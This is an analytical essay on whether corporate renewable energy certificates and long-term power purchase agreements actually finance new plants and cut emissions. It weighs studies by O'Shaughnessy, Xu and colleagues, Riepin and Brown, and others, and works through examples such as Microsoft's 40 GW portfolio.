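*Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*, a Bloomberg article reposted by Gillenwater (2022), reports that of 77 companies that bought certificates and seemed to be cutting emissions fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, only 38 may really have been doing so. Bjørn and his co-authors estimated that 42% of the Scope 2 cuts that companies had pledged would not be real.

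The 42% is a projection that assumes companies keep using certificates as before, but some said they would change. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, planned to get 70% of its renewable electricity from long-term contracts or its own sites by 2025, up from about 20% in 2021. In the United States as a whole, PPAs overtook unbundled certificates in 2023, according to O'Shaughnessy, Jena and Salyer. Among RE100 members, however, the share of PPAs was falling. A later study of stricter accounting rules, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, found that 206 companies had more than doubled their certificate purchases by 2022, typically from a 2019 baseline.

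The 2022 study also did not test whether certificates lead to new plants. It relied on earlier research for that and worked out the implications for companies' accounts. Much of the earlier research came from a small group of researchers. Gillenwater worked on the 2013, 2014 and 2018 papers, and Brander worked on the 2018 paper and the 2022 study. If the wind-farm studies were wrong, the gap between 31% and 10% would no longer measure exaggeration. Some support comes from outside the group, in a National Renewable Energy Laboratory report that Gillenwater and his co-authors cite. In that report, written partly in response to the critics, Holt, Sumner and Bird (2011) accepted that voluntary certificates generally do not drive new projects by themselves, though they said this depends on the market.

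### The defence of certificates

Defenders of certificates argue that small sums matter because renewable developers make so little profit. O'Shaughnessy, who wrote his study for the EPA's programme for green-power buyers, puts the median developer's annual financial return at about 2% over the past decade. If certificates add to the profit on a wind farm that was going ahead anyway, the developer has more money for the next one, an effect he thinks studies of individual projects miss. He uses this reasoning to estimate the effect of the whole voluntary market.

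The argument is plausible, and it exposes a gap in the 2014 study, which treats each farm as if its developer would never build another. But it rests mainly on economic theory. Developers could put the extra profit towards another farm or pay it to shareholders, and O'Shaughnessy does not trace the profit far enough to show which happened.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the price reaches the plant. Brander and his co-authors think the price of a voluntary certificate largely reflects marketing and transaction costs. O'Shaughnessy says nobody has given evidence for this, and allows 6–10% of the price for fees. If he is right, our wind farm keeps at least $630,000 of its $700,000. That strengthens the case for buying certificates from new plants, but not from old dams.

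More recently, O'Shaughnessy interviewed people in the renewable energy market, including four large American developers, for a report summarised in the Center for Resource Solutions' *Exploring the Role of RECs in Renewable Energy Deployment*. The developers said that certificates routinely fill a "missing money" gap that decides whether a project goes ahead. They estimated that certificates account for about 5–25% of revenue in many long-term deals that set a single price for power and certificates.

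Developers know their own finances better than an outside modeller does, so this evidence deserves some weight. But developers sell certificates and the Center for Resource Solutions runs Green-e, so neither is neutral. The bigger problem is that the 5–25% figure comes from long-term deals that include the power, so it is weak evidence about a company that buys only certificates, one year at a time.

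The defence is much stronger for long-term contracts, in which a company agrees to buy a plant's certificates for many years without buying its power. Barraza and Sequera describe a product called "Additionality RECs", in which the buyer agrees a fixed price for certificates from a project still under development. The developer can then show the contract to a bank before construction starts.

For the wind farm that needed $31 per MWh, a three-year contract at $2 per certificate was worth 48 cents per MWh over the farm's lifetime, which left it short. A 15-year contract at the same price is worth about $1.60, which is enough to get it built. But under the longer contract, the buyer takes on the risk that certificates will later sell for 35 cents while it is still paying $2.

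Some buyers sign long-term contracts for certificates. O'Shaughnessy, Jena and Salyer found that certificate contracts of at least six years supported about 46% of sales in American utilities' green-tariff programmes for households and small businesses. They had no precise figure for companies that buy unbundled certificates.

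## How long-term power contracts finance new plants

A wind farm costs a lot to build and little to run, so the developer has to borrow most of the money before selling any power. The repayments are the same every year, whatever the price of electricity. A bank therefore cares less about what the farm will earn on average than about what it will earn in a bad year. A power purchase agreement (PPA) can completely change what the farm earns in a bad year, while certificates sold at $2 each barely affect it.

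### What the contract does

The developer of the same 100 MW wind farm, which would generate 350,400 MWh a year, has a site and a grid connection but hasn't started building. A company signs a 15-year virtual PPA at $35 per MWh, and the developer takes the contract to a bank. The company pays nothing until the farm opens. From then on, the two sides settle the difference between the market price and $35.

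| Average market price | Farm's sales | Settlement | Farm's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $4.20m | company pays $8.06m | $12.26m |
| $25 | $8.76m | company pays $3.50m | $12.26m |
| $35 | $12.26m | none | $12.26m |
| $50 | $17.52m | farm pays $5.26m | $12.26m |

Suppose the farm costs $4 million a year to run. Without the contract, a year with power at $12 leaves only $0.2 million for loan repayments. At 6% interest over 15 years, that would repay a loan of about $2 million. With the contract, the farm has $8.3 million left in the same year, enough to repay about $80 million on the same terms. A bank would lend less than that to leave itself a margin.

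The company now bears the risk of low prices and gets the benefit of high ones. How much low prices hurt it depends on how it buys its own electricity. If its bill follows the same market price, then when that price is $25 it saves on the bill what it pays the farm, and both sides have in effect fixed their price at $35. A company with a fixed tariff, or with factories in another region, has made a 15-year bet on power prices.

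The contract may also cost the company more, on average, than buying certificates separately. If the market price stays at $30, the company pays the farm about $1.75 million a year and gets certificates it could have bought for $0.7 million. The extra $1 million or so is the cost of helping to finance a plant.

Some risk stays with the farm. The contract fixes the price of each MWh but not how many the farm produces, so if weak wind cuts output by 10%, income also falls by 10%. Negative prices are a growing problem too. When the market price is −$10, a buyer with a simple contract owes the farm $45 for every MWh. According to S&P Global's *Clean energy procurement held up in 2025 with more diversified approaches* (2026), European companies now want shorter contracts and more protection against low prices. That is understandable, but the bank again has to account for any risk the buyer no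 longer takes.

In *De-risking renewable energy investments*, Sánchez Canales and Hirth (2026) used production records from 63 German onshore wind parks to test how much long-term contracts help with borrowing. They calculated what each park would have earned from 2014 to 2023 without a contract and with various long-term public contracts. One type settles like a virtual PPA, except that the government takes the company's place. They assumed a strict lender, who would lend only as much as the park could have repaid in every one of the ten years. Without a contract, most parks could not borrow at all, because they would have earned too little in at least one year. With a contract, they could borrow amounts in line with real projects, where debt usually covers 40–90% of the investment.

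Borrowing matters so much because shareholders want a far higher return than banks. On the study's assumptions, a 100 MW park costs €150 million. Paying that off over 30 years would take about €5.9 million a year with only debt at 1.15%, and €15.9 million with only shareholders' money at 10%. The assumed interest rate is very low, though. At 5%, the debt would cost €9.8 million a year, so borrowing would save about €6.1 million a year instead of €10 million.

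Developers can't easily get this protection elsewhere. Sánchez Canales and Hirth note that financial markets typically trade electricity only up to five years ahead, while a wind farm's investors must plan for 25 to 35 years. According to O'Shaughnessy, more than 90% of the off-site renewable capacity that opened in the United States in 2023 had some kind of long-term contract.

### A few companies buy most of the power

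Utilities and other electricity suppliers sign most long-term power contracts in the United States, but companies have become a large part of the market. O'Shaughnessy counts at least 230 voluntary buyers with contracts for more than 72 GW of wind and solar by the end of 2024. Their contracts supported about 34% of the off-site renewable capacity that opened in 2023.

Voluntary buyers also tend to offer developers better terms. In his data on physical PPAs, 73% of contracts with voluntary buyers had fixed prices, compared with 56% of contracts with electricity suppliers.

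Corporate clean-energy buying fell worldwide in 2025. BloombergNEF's *Corporate Clean Energy Buying Fell in 2025* (2026) counted 55.9 GW of new deals, down 10% from the 2024 record and the first fall in nearly a decade. S&P Global counted 66 GW, down 21%. The two disagree on whether buying rose or fell in America. BloombergNEF found a record 29.5 GW in the United States, while S&P Global found that buying in North America fell by 21% to 24 GW. Both work largely from deals that companies announce, and they evidently differ on what to include.

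The sources agree that a few technology companies dominate the market. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed 49% of the global volume in BloombergNEF's count. The number of companies signing deals in the United States fell by 51%, to 33.

The trend continued in the first half of 2026, when American buyers signed 96 deals for 28.1 GW, up from about 22.4 GW a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Solar power purchase contracts dominate first half of 2026* (2026). Meta and Google alone accounted for 58% of the total, even though it includes purchases by utilities. In another S&P Global count, which covers corporate deals in North America, the four big technology companies accounted for 76% of the volume in the last quarter of 2025 and 90% in early 2026.

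These companies need power for data centres and care less and less whether it is renewable. About 7.5 GW of the contracts in the first half of 2026 were for nuclear power, which is low-carbon but does not count towards an RE100 target.

### Microsoft's 40 GW

Microsoft signed its first power purchase agreement, for 110 MW, in 2013. It now has contracts for about 40 GW, tying it with Amazon as the largest corporate buyer, according to S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026). About a quarter of that capacity comes from one agreement with the developer Brookfield, for plants due between 2026 and 2030. ITPro's *Microsoft says 100% of its global electricity consumption is now matched* reports that 19 GW of the 40 GW is running and the rest should open within five years.

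Microsoft's reported emissions rose sharply while it was building this portfolio. The table uses figures from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), for years ending in June.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (TWh) | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Scope 2, location-based (million tonnes) | 9.96 | 12.03 |
| Scope 2, market-based (million tonnes) | 0.26 | 2.71 |

Most of the tenfold jump in the market-based figure is an accounting effect, because in February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying unbundled certificates on short contracts. The change did not make any power station burn more coal. The 21% rise in the location-based figure is more worrying, because it reflects Microsoft's growing use of electricity from grids that still burn fossil fuels.

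Meanwhile, Microsoft increased the purchases more likely to finance new plants. Its published "direct" renewable share, which leaves out those short-term certificates, rose from 78% of its total to 100% of a larger total, or from about 23 TWh to 37 TWh. Its buying therefore probably improved in the same year that its accounts got much worse.

However, the 100% figure includes the renewable part of the ordinary grid mix, which Microsoft would have received without signing any contracts. Without that part, Microsoft matched 34.5 TWh, or 93% of its electricity use.

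Even 93% seems too high given the emissions. If the other 2.5 TWh had caused all 2.71 million tonnes, each MWh would have emitted more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is more than a typical coal plant emits. Microsoft probably counts surplus renewable power in one region against its electricity use in another. Three-quarters of the market-based emissions were in Asia and almost none were in North America. RE100 could not check for such a mismatch without Microsoft's country figures.

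Electricity is also only one source of emissions, and a PPA does not reduce those from the cement and steel used to build data centres. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) attributes a 25% rise in total emissions mainly to building data centres and to the pause in certificates. Emissions from capital goods, which include the buildings and servers, rose by about 2.8 million tonnes, slightly more than market-based Scope 2 emissions did.

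### Why smaller companies seldom sign

A company that only just qualifies for RE100 uses 100,000 MWh a year, less than a third of what our wind farm produces. Developers would rather deal with one large buyer than with four small ones. The EPA's (2023) list of American contracts includes a 12-year virtual PPA for about 261,000 MWh a year with the retailer Target, and a 15-year one for about 252,000 MWh with Kimberly-Clark, which makes tissues and nappies.

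The possible losses are also daunting for a smaller firm. If our 100,000 MWh company signed for all its electricity at $35 per MWh and the market price averaged $25, it would pay out $15 million over 15 years. It would need people who can judge that risk and a finance director willing to accept it. The bank also has to believe that the company will still be able to pay in year 15. Zach Banks, a lawyer who works on energy financing, told S&P Global that the big technology companies attract developers because their credit is so good.

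PPAs have recently become harder for buyers to secure. Prices for North American wind and solar PPAs rose by 9% in 2025, according to Trellis' *As renewable energy economics shift, smaller buyers get creative*. Cardinal Health, an American healthcare company, lost several virtual PPAs it was considering to other buyers. It now favours developers who offer simple terms, even when a more complicated contract would be cheaper.

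The Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA) exists partly to deal with these problems. Four environmental non-profits, including the World Resources Institute (WRI), created it as the Renewable Energy Buyers Alliance because many companies wanted renewable power but did not know how to buy it. WRI's *Renewable Energy Buyers* explains that companies had few chances to learn from each other. CEBA trains buyers, connects them with developers and lobbies for markets in which companies can sign PPAs. It has more than 375 members, including buyers, suppliers and advisers. In March 2026 it quietly replaced "Clean" in its name with "Corporate", according to Trellis' *Clean energy trade group CEBA refreshes its leadership* (2026).

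Training cannot make up for a company's small size, so some buyers sign together. In one European deal, Philips, Heineken, Signify and the chemicals company Nouryon agreed to buy 330,000 MWh a year for ten years, nearly as much as our wind farm generates. In the United States, a group of Walmart's suppliers, including Levi Strauss and Amy's Kitchen, jointly contracted for about 250,000 MWh a year from a wind farm. The suppliers' deal took two years of education and negotiation, according to Trellis' *Walmart suppliers join forces to buy renewable electricity*.

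The obvious drawback of buying together is delay. PV Tech warns that members may have conflicting motives and timetables, and that some may be unhappy with the compromise. Joint buying also helps more with small size than with weak credit, since a bank still needs each member to be able to pay. That may be why so many of the participants are large companies such as Heineken and GSK.

The volumes are still modest. Schneider Electric's *Unlocking Renewable Electricity at Scale Through Collaborative Procurement* reports 38 PPAs signed through the buying groups it advises. These have secured more than 1.4 TWh from new plants, about as much as four of our example wind farms produce, and Schneider Electric expects another 5 TWh within two or three years. The company earns money from these deals, so it has no reason to undercount them.

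### How much the coalitions had to do with it

CEBA (2026) counts 27.3 GW of clean energy deals announced by American companies in 2025 and more than 130 GW since 2014. Its early goal was to help bring about 60 GW by 2025. The count covers only new or substantially rebuilt projects, so old hydropower doesn't inflate it. But it includes every corporate deal CEBA can find, even those CEBA had no part in.

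Amazon and Meta are not on Climate Group's current list of RE100 members, though Amazon says it has been the world's largest corporate buyer of renewable energy for five years running, and Meta was the largest American buyer in the first half of 2026. Google and Microsoft both joined in 2015, but Microsoft had signed its first PPA two years earlier, before RE100 existed. Companies with fast-growing data centres have good reasons to sign PPAs without a pledge, because they need the electricity and a long contract protects them against rising prices.

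Coalitions may still have been useful. Amazon and Meta were outside RE100, but they sit on the board of CEBA, another buyer coalition, along with Google and Microsoft. Early buyers had to work out how a company that isn't a utility could sign a 15-year power contract, and CEBA helped spread what they learned. That presumably made it cheaper for later buyers to sign, though it's hard to estimate how many GW this added.

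The case for RE100 itself is weaker, because it gives a PPA no more credit than a certificate. Some members may have signed PPAs because they had a public target to meet, but the biggest buyers seem to have had enough reasons of their own to sign them.

Joint purchases are the clearest example of collective buying that made a difference, because some participants could not have signed a PPA alone, but they are a tiny part of the market. Smaller buyers have also dropped out despite CEBA's help. CEBA reports that 40% fewer companies took part in the American market in 2025 than in 2024, with fewer newcomers than in any year since 2016.

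### Whether a PPA adds a plant

Time wrote in an article about Amazon's purchases that companies with PPAs can "legitimately argue" that giant projects would not have happened without them. This argument is far better than the one for $2 certificates, and I think it is at least partly right for many contracts. But a company can also sign a PPA that doesn't lead to any additional renewable capacity.

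A long-term contract may buy power from an old plant. Microsoft's agreement with Brookfield includes the output of Hawks Nest, a hydroelectric plant in West Virginia that is nearly 100 years old. Brookfield is modernising it, so the deal may add some output, but the plant was already generating most of the power. Microsoft's 20-year contract for power from a closed nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island is much more likely to add supply, because the reactor was producing nothing and the contract supports its restart.

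When a company signs a contract with a new plant, the main doubt is whether another buyer would have signed instead. O'Shaughnessy, who defends voluntary buying, accepts that a project might have found a different customer. This happened when other companies took contracts that Cardinal Health was considering. If Cardinal Health had signed first, it could have announced that it had enabled a new plant, even though the plant would have been built without it.

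O'Shaughnessy replies that utilities probably could not replace corporate buyers at the same speed and scale. That is a good argument that companies matter as a group, but a much weaker one that any single company matters in a market where other buyers are waiting. A single buyer matters more where projects are struggling to find customers. In Europe in 2025, PPA prices fell below what some projects needed to break even, according to S&P Global. A company willing to pay enough above the market price there could well determine whether a plant gets built.

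A subsidy might also have been enough, since the German contracts that Sánchez Canales and Hirth studied let wind parks borrow without any corporate buyer. Suppose a park gives up its place in a government auction and signs a PPA instead. If other parks were waiting for that place, one of them can take it, and the PPA makes room for an extra plant. If the auction had places to spare, the corporate buyer only takes over a cost that the government would have paid, which saves taxpayers money but adds no extra plant to the grid.

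Finally, a company can keep the PPA and sell the certificates that come with it. Say it has a contract for 100,000 MWh a year from a new solar farm in Massachusetts, where state law requires electricity suppliers to have local certificates and they will pay $30 for each. The company sells them the farm's certificates and buys the same number from Texas for $2 each. It makes $2.8 million a year from the swap and still claims 100% renewable electricity. The suppliers count the solar farm's output towards a quota they had to meet anyway, so they need less from other new plants.

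The swap can be legitimate. The company may need the $2.8 million to afford the PPA, and the solar farm can still use the contract to get a bank loan. But the company's renewable claim now rests on the Texan certificates, and its contract may only have helped suppliers meet existing legal requirements. Drawing on statements from companies in the EPA's green-power programme, O'Shaughnessy reports that swaps mostly involve solar farms in north-eastern states with solar quotas. A company has little to gain from a swap in Texas, where certificates are already cheap.

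## Whether corporate buying raised total supply or cut emissions

American companies and other voluntary buyers had signed enough long-term contracts by 2024 to cover about 137 TWh of wind and solar power a year, on O’Shaughnessy's estimate. Without those contracts the country would probably have generated less renewable electricity, but not 137 TWh less. Some of the plants would have found other customers, and some took the place of plants that other developers then did not build. The effect on total supply is:

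net new supply = contracted supply × (1 − displaced share)

The displaced share is the fraction of the contracted output that renewable plants would have supplied anyway. The table applies the formula to the 100 MW wind farm and to all the American contracts.

| Displaced share | Net new supply from one wind farm | Net new supply from all the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350,400 MWh | 137 TWh |
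| 50% | 175,200 MWh | 68.5 TWh |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A company's accounts look the same in every row, and so does its recognised share under RE100's rules.

Nobody can measure the displaced share directly, because that would require observing the same grid over the same years without the contracts. Researchers have instead modelled the grid with and without corporate buyers, or estimated how developers respond to extra revenue. Their estimates range from almost no effect to a quarter of American renewable deployment over a decade, although the researchers were not all estimating the same thing.

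Displacement can also happen among existing plants. *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a large technology company that buys more power from a low-emission generator. Another customer of that generator may then switch to a dirtier generator, and the grid runs as before. An AI buyers' coalition would have the same problem if a developer sold coalition members a carefully tested model and everyone else a less tested one.

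Emissions also depend on what the new supply replaces. A new MWh saves roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide if it replaces coal power, less than half of that if it replaces gas, and nothing if it arrives on a sunny afternoon when solar farms are already switching off for lack of demand.

### A model of the western United States

*System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, by Xu, Ricks and colleagues, compared the western American grid in 2030 with and without corporate buyers. It came out as a working paper in September 2023, and the final version appeared in the journal *Joule* in early 2024.

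They used a capacity-expansion model, a program that calculates which power plants, batteries and transmission lines to build or close to meet demand at the lowest total cost. Well-informed developers in a competitive market should choose to build roughly the same system. The model had six zones and included state policies as of 2021 and the federal tax credits that Congress passed in 2022.

In the main cases, companies with 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand took part, either in California or in Wyoming and Colorado. In California, 10% came to about 19 TWh a year. The companies followed one of three strategies:

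- Annual matching: they bought as much clean power over the year as they used.
- Hourly matching: they covered between 84% and 100% of their use with clean power generated in the same hour.
- Emissions matching: they bought enough clean power to cancel out their estimated emissions, based on which plants would respond to a small change in demand at that moment. Amazon and Meta are among the companies that favour this approach.

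Under all three, companies could buy only from new plants in their own zone. RE100's rules are much looser, since they accept older plants and treat most of Europe as one market. Conditions for annual matching were therefore more favorable in the model than they are in practice.

Corporate buying did almost nothing to raise the total supply of renewable power or cut emissions. Companies bought whatever was cheapest, which was solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. The extra solar pushed down the price of power around midday, so other developers built less solar, and coal and gas plants ran about as much as before.

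In most of these cases, annual matching also cost the companies nothing extra, because the plants they bought from would have been profitable without those purchases. The exception was California with 25% participation, where matching cost $4 per MWh and cut emissions at a cost of $180 per tonne. That implies a cut of about 0.02 tonnes for each MWh the companies used. Emissions would have fallen by about 0.25 tonnes per MWh if the companies had stopped using electricity.

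Emissions matching did no better, because over several years a new solar farm mostly replaces another solar farm that would otherwise have been built. The purchase looks effective if the calculation treats the set of power plants as fixed, since a gas plant does reduce its output on a typical afternoon when the new solar farm starts generating. EPRI, an American research institute funded largely by electric utilities, also found in *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* that estimates from past grid emissions can differ greatly from the long-run effect.

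Hourly matching was far more effective. In California, matching 100% of the companies' consumption hour by hour cut emissions by more than the 0.25 tonnes per MWh that would have been saved if they had used no electricity, because they had to buy more generation than they needed and sold some of it to others. Solar farms don't generate at night, so the companies also paid for batteries and, where the model included them, long-duration storage or gas plants with carbon capture. Developers would not have built these advanced plants without a committed buyer, so the plants did not displace similar projects.

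Hourly matching was also expensive, especially in California:

| | California | Wyoming and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of 84% hourly matching, per MWh | $8 | about $1 |
| Extra cost of 100% hourly matching, per MWh | up to $27 | $6 to $15 |
| Cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided | $60 to $80 | $20 to $40 |

With half of business demand in California taking part, the extra cost of 100% matching reached nearly $40 per MWh, about twenty times the price of an ordinary certificate.

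Even hourly matching can fail to cut emissions much if companies may sell unlimited surplus power. In one Wyoming and Colorado case, buyers contracted for more than five times as much generation as they used, nearly all of it wind, so even the low output on a calm day covered their needs. They sold the surplus to other customers, which displaced wind farms that developers would have built anyway and eliminated almost all of the emissions benefit.

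### Why annual matching displaced other plants

The researchers explained the result in written answers after ESIG's webinar *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies*. State laws required non-hydro renewable power equal to about 34% of western demand. In the model, developers built enough to supply 43%, because wind and solar were cheap and the tax credits were generous, so corporate buyers could claim certificates from the surplus without anyone building more.

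Suppose developers would build plants producing 100 TWh a year without corporate buyers. If companies contract for 60 TWh of new output, all of it can come from those plants, so net new supply is zero and the displaced share is 100%. If they contract for 130 TWh, at least 30 TWh has to come from plants that developers would not otherwise have built, and the displaced share falls to 77%. This is why annual matching had a larger effect in the model once half or all of California's business demand took part, though it still achieved less than half of what removing the companies' electricity demand would have.

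Xu and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a rule that 80% of western electricity must be carbon-free, above the 74% the model reached without it. Suppliers then needed every available certificate, so if a company claimed some, developers had to build more carbon-free generation. Under this rule, annual matching cut emissions in every case and cost about $1 to $3 per MWh. It also became the cheapest of the three strategies, at $10 to $40 per tonne, compared with $20 to $100 for full hourly matching.

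The researchers say their near-zero result applies to a particular set of policies. They think annual matching probably did work in the past in states whose renewable requirements were hard to meet. Princeton's engineering school made a broader claim, calling annual matching "almost entirely ineffective" at reducing long-term emissions in the United States, but the model covered only western buyers. In their webinar answers, the researchers said they expected a surplus in the windy middle of the country, where state requirements are weak, but possibly a much smaller one in New York, New England and the mid-Atlantic states.

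The model's most important assumption is that developers build every profitable plant. It leaves out how they finance construction. When asked who would finance the projects, the researchers said that if there was money to be made, "someone will figure out how to get that generator built". But developers often use a long-term corporate contract to get a loan. Leaving out financing will therefore lead the model to overstate how many plants would go ahead without corporate buyers, and so overstate the displaced share of PPAs.

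This weakens the result for annual matching much more than the result for hourly matching. A lack of finance might keep a profitable solar farm from being built, but the storage and carbon-capture plants in the hourly cases were already unprofitable.

The model also left out plants that a corporate buyer saves from closure, so its results are of little use for judging deals such as Microsoft's contract to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. It probably understates the cost of hourly matching, because it used one year's weather, let all the companies pool their purchases, and assumed they knew in advance how much power they would need in every hour.

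Google, which has committed to hourly matching, partly funded the study through a grant. Meta, which favours emissions matching, sponsored a rival modelling study by the consultancy E3. Xu and colleagues say they kept full editorial independence. They also published their code and data, which is a better safeguard than their statement.

### Other models of America and Europe

Riepin and Brown (2024), also supported by a grant from Google, got a very different result for Europe. They modelled the European grid in 37 zones and assumed that buyers representing 10% of commercial and industrial demand in one zone bought from new local plants. In Germany, annual matching cut emissions by 11.1 million tonnes a year, and full hourly matching cut them by 14 million.

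*System Effects of Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2025) found a large advantage in the United States for hourly matching combined with new, local plants. *Literature Review on the Consequential Effects of Matching Rules* (Malissard and Bertrand, 2026) gives the tonnages from the 2026 version of that study. In the table, both annual and hourly matching require new local plants, and "hourly matching" means 100% hourly matching.

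| Study and buyers | Annual matching (million tonnes cut) | Hourly matching (million tonnes cut) | Annual as a share of hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, California, 10% | about 0 | about 5 | about 0 |
| Bistline and colleagues, United States, 10% | 1 | 42 | 2% |
| Bistline and colleagues, United States, 50% | 20 | 466 | 4% |
| Riepin and Brown, Ireland in 2030, 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
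| Riepin and Brown, Germany in 2025, 10% | 11.1 | 14 | 79% |

The German buyers used about 33 TWh, so annual matching cut emissions by roughly 0.33 tonnes per MWh. That is more than the 0.24 tonnes that an average MWh from the German grid would have caused. A cut that large would be impossible if the purchases had displaced almost only other renewables.

Government policy is the most likely reason for the difference. Riepin and Brown required every country to meet its national renewable target, and corporate purchases appear to come on top of those targets. The American test with the 80% rule was similar, and annual matching also worked there. If so, the two models treat displacement in mostly the same way and differ in whether a government target or developers' profits determine how many plants get built.

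The European assumption favors corporate buyers. Governments normally count every wind farm toward their national targets, whoever pays for it. If a government holds smaller auctions because companies are building a lot, it still meets its target and the corporate purchases have added nothing.

The European figures also count only emissions in the buyers' own zone and assume fixed carbon prices of €80 per tonne for 2025 and €130 for 2030. But the EU caps total emissions from power and heavy industry and lets the carbon price vary. When German power stations burn less coal, they need fewer emission permits, and a steelworks elsewhere can buy the spare ones. Unless the EU cancels those permits, part of the 11.1 million tonnes saved would be emitted elsewhere.

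In Europe too, the last few per cent of hourly matching raised costs sharply. With only wind, solar and batteries, a 98% target in Ireland cost 54% more than annual matching, and going from 98% to 100% more than doubled the cost. If long-duration storage and advanced plants were available, full hourly matching cost only 15% more than annual matching. Those technologies are not yet commercially mature, so 15% is optimistic for a company buying now.

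The American estimates also differ. EPRI's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* puts the carbon reductions from annual matching at 13–38% of those from hourly matching, far above the 2–4% in the table. That paper and the source of the 2–4% range have almost the same title and look like versions of one project, so the gap probably comes from different assumptions about policy, participation or technology. The lower figures should not be treated as precise.

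Hourly matching alone may not achieve much either. A company can meet an hourly target by buying night-time power from an old dam, for example, which leaves the grid unchanged. In the same American modelling, hourly matching by 10% of business demand had little or no effect if companies could use either existing plants or distant ones. At 50% participation, hourly matching cut emissions by 224 million tonnes if the plants had to be local, 275 million if they had to be new, and 466 million if they had to be both.

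The costs varied widely by region. Bistline and colleagues put the premium at $11 to $63 per MWh nationally across their scenarios, and $1 to $130 in individual regions. In all of these models, a fixed share of companies must take part at any price. Malissard and Bertrand point out that real companies could drop out, and that nobody has shown what they would pay for hourly certificates.

In a 2026 study by Gagnon and Brown, hourly matching by 15% of American business demand cut emissions about as much as annual matching by 25%, in a scenario with little government support. Hourly certificates cost $20 per MWh and annual ones $12, so either approach cost $300 for every 100 MWh of total business demand (15 × $20 or 25 × $12). Hourly matching required fewer companies to take part, but each paid more per MWh. Annual matching required a certificate price about six times today's $2.

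### Whether the 2025 tax-credit cuts change the answer

Much of the surplus in the western model came from federal tax credits, which Congress cut sharply in July 2025. Fewer plants will therefore be profitable on their own, which should lower the displaced share.

In the earlier example, suppose the cuts reduce what developers would build unaided from 100 TWh to 40 TWh. If companies still contract for 60 TWh, they add 20 TWh to total supply, and the displaced share falls from 100% to 67%. Corporate buying becomes more useful, but the grid gets 60 TWh of new renewable power instead of 100 TWh.

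The study by Gagnon and Brown comes closest to testing whether corporate buying raised total supply or cut emissions. It compared a supportive scenario, with the 2022 tax credits and federal limits on power-plant emissions, with one that had weaker incentives and higher renewable costs. According to Malissard and Bertrand, annual matching had almost no effect on average in the supportive scenario and a more noticeable effect in the other. But emissions reductions became significant only when about a quarter of commercial and industrial demand took part. RE100 members account for far less than that in most markets.

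The cuts make a near-100% displaced share less likely for American contracts signed from now on, but they do not by themselves make annual matching effective. The 20 TWh in the example comes from plants that lose money at market prices, and companies would have to pay the difference. RE100's rules let them buy cheap certificates from existing plants instead.

Certificate prices are a rough check on whether voluntary demand affects supply. Xu and colleagues suggest that high prices would indicate that supply had become scarce enough for voluntary demand to matter. In December 2025, five months after the law passed, Texas wind certificates still cost about $2. That points to a continuing surplus, but the evidence is early because plants that started construction in time for the full credit will keep opening for several years.

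### The estimate that companies drove 7–25% of deployment

O'Shaughnessy doubts that any of this modelling describes the real market. He estimates that voluntary buyers, including households as well as companies, drove 7–25% of American non-hydropower renewable deployment between 2014 and 2023, and 17–60% of the deployment beyond what state laws required.

His method starts with revenue. He puts the average voluntary certificate at $2.20 to $3.70 over the decade, weighted towards the later years when sales and prices were higher. The average power contract paid about $25.80 per MWh, so certificates raised revenue by 8.4–14.4%. He then multiplies by the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. He assumes it is between 2 and 3:

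low estimate: 2 × 8.4% = 17%

high estimate: 3 × 14.4% = 43%

That covers only certificate revenue. To reach 60%, he assumes that buyers drove all 530 TWh sold under long-term contracts, and applies the elasticity only to the other 1,028 TWh of voluntary sales. This gives 669 to 939 TWh, or 43–60% of all voluntary sales. Voluntary sales made up about 41% of American renewable sales outside hydropower, so the full range of 17–60% of voluntary sales equals 7–25% of all non-hydropower renewable deployment.

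The arithmetic is slightly too favourable because an elasticity gives the increase over what supply would otherwise have been. If extra revenue raises supply by 43%, the extra part is only 30% of the new total. Correcting for this lowers the range from 7–25% to about 6–22%.

The elasticity is a much bigger uncertainty. He knows of only one study that has estimated it, at 2.7. It covered certificates that state law requires suppliers to buy. Developers can count on that demand, whereas most companies buy unbundled certificates a year at a time. If developers give voluntary revenue less weight when they decide what to build, the true elasticity is lower, and at 0.5 the low estimate would fall from 17% to 4%.

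The estimate would also be smaller at today's prices. A $2 certificate is now worth about 3–4% of the price in a new solar contract, so with the same elasticities, certificate revenue would raise supply outside state mandates by about 6–12%.

His objection to the models is stronger than his own estimate. The models compare the real world with one in which developers build many plants and sell the power on the open market. He argues that this market hardly exists, since less than 10% of the off-site renewable capacity that opened in 2023 had no long-term contract. Real projects also face local opposition, late permits and long waits for a grid connection, so many plants that look profitable in a model never get built.

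The contract figures only partly support him. Voluntary buyers backed about 34% of that capacity, and well over half had a long-term contract with someone else, usually a utility. Developers can evidently find other customers, though perhaps not quickly enough to replace every corporate buyer. Limits on grid connections may even count against him. If a region can connect only ten projects a year, a corporate contract for one of them determines which project gets connected without raising the total.

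O'Shaughnessy also says that his method is "not suitable for analysis of additionality". If a company's contract gets a wind farm its loan, he counts the farm as driven by that company, even if another buyer was waiting to sign. His upper estimate therefore assumes that the displaced share of long-term contracts is zero, whereas the western model is used to estimate that share.

The two results can both be true because he asks whose money paid for the existing plants, while the modellers ask how many fewer plants there would be without that money. Only the modellers' result shows whether corporate buying changed how electricity is produced.

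The two analyses also cover different years. His covers 2014–2023, while the western model projects to 2030 under tax credits that Congress has since cut. Some state requirements were hard to meet during 2014–2023, which would have made voluntary purchases in those states more effective. But about 72% of voluntary supply in 2023 came from states without binding requirements, where the case for a large effect is weaker.

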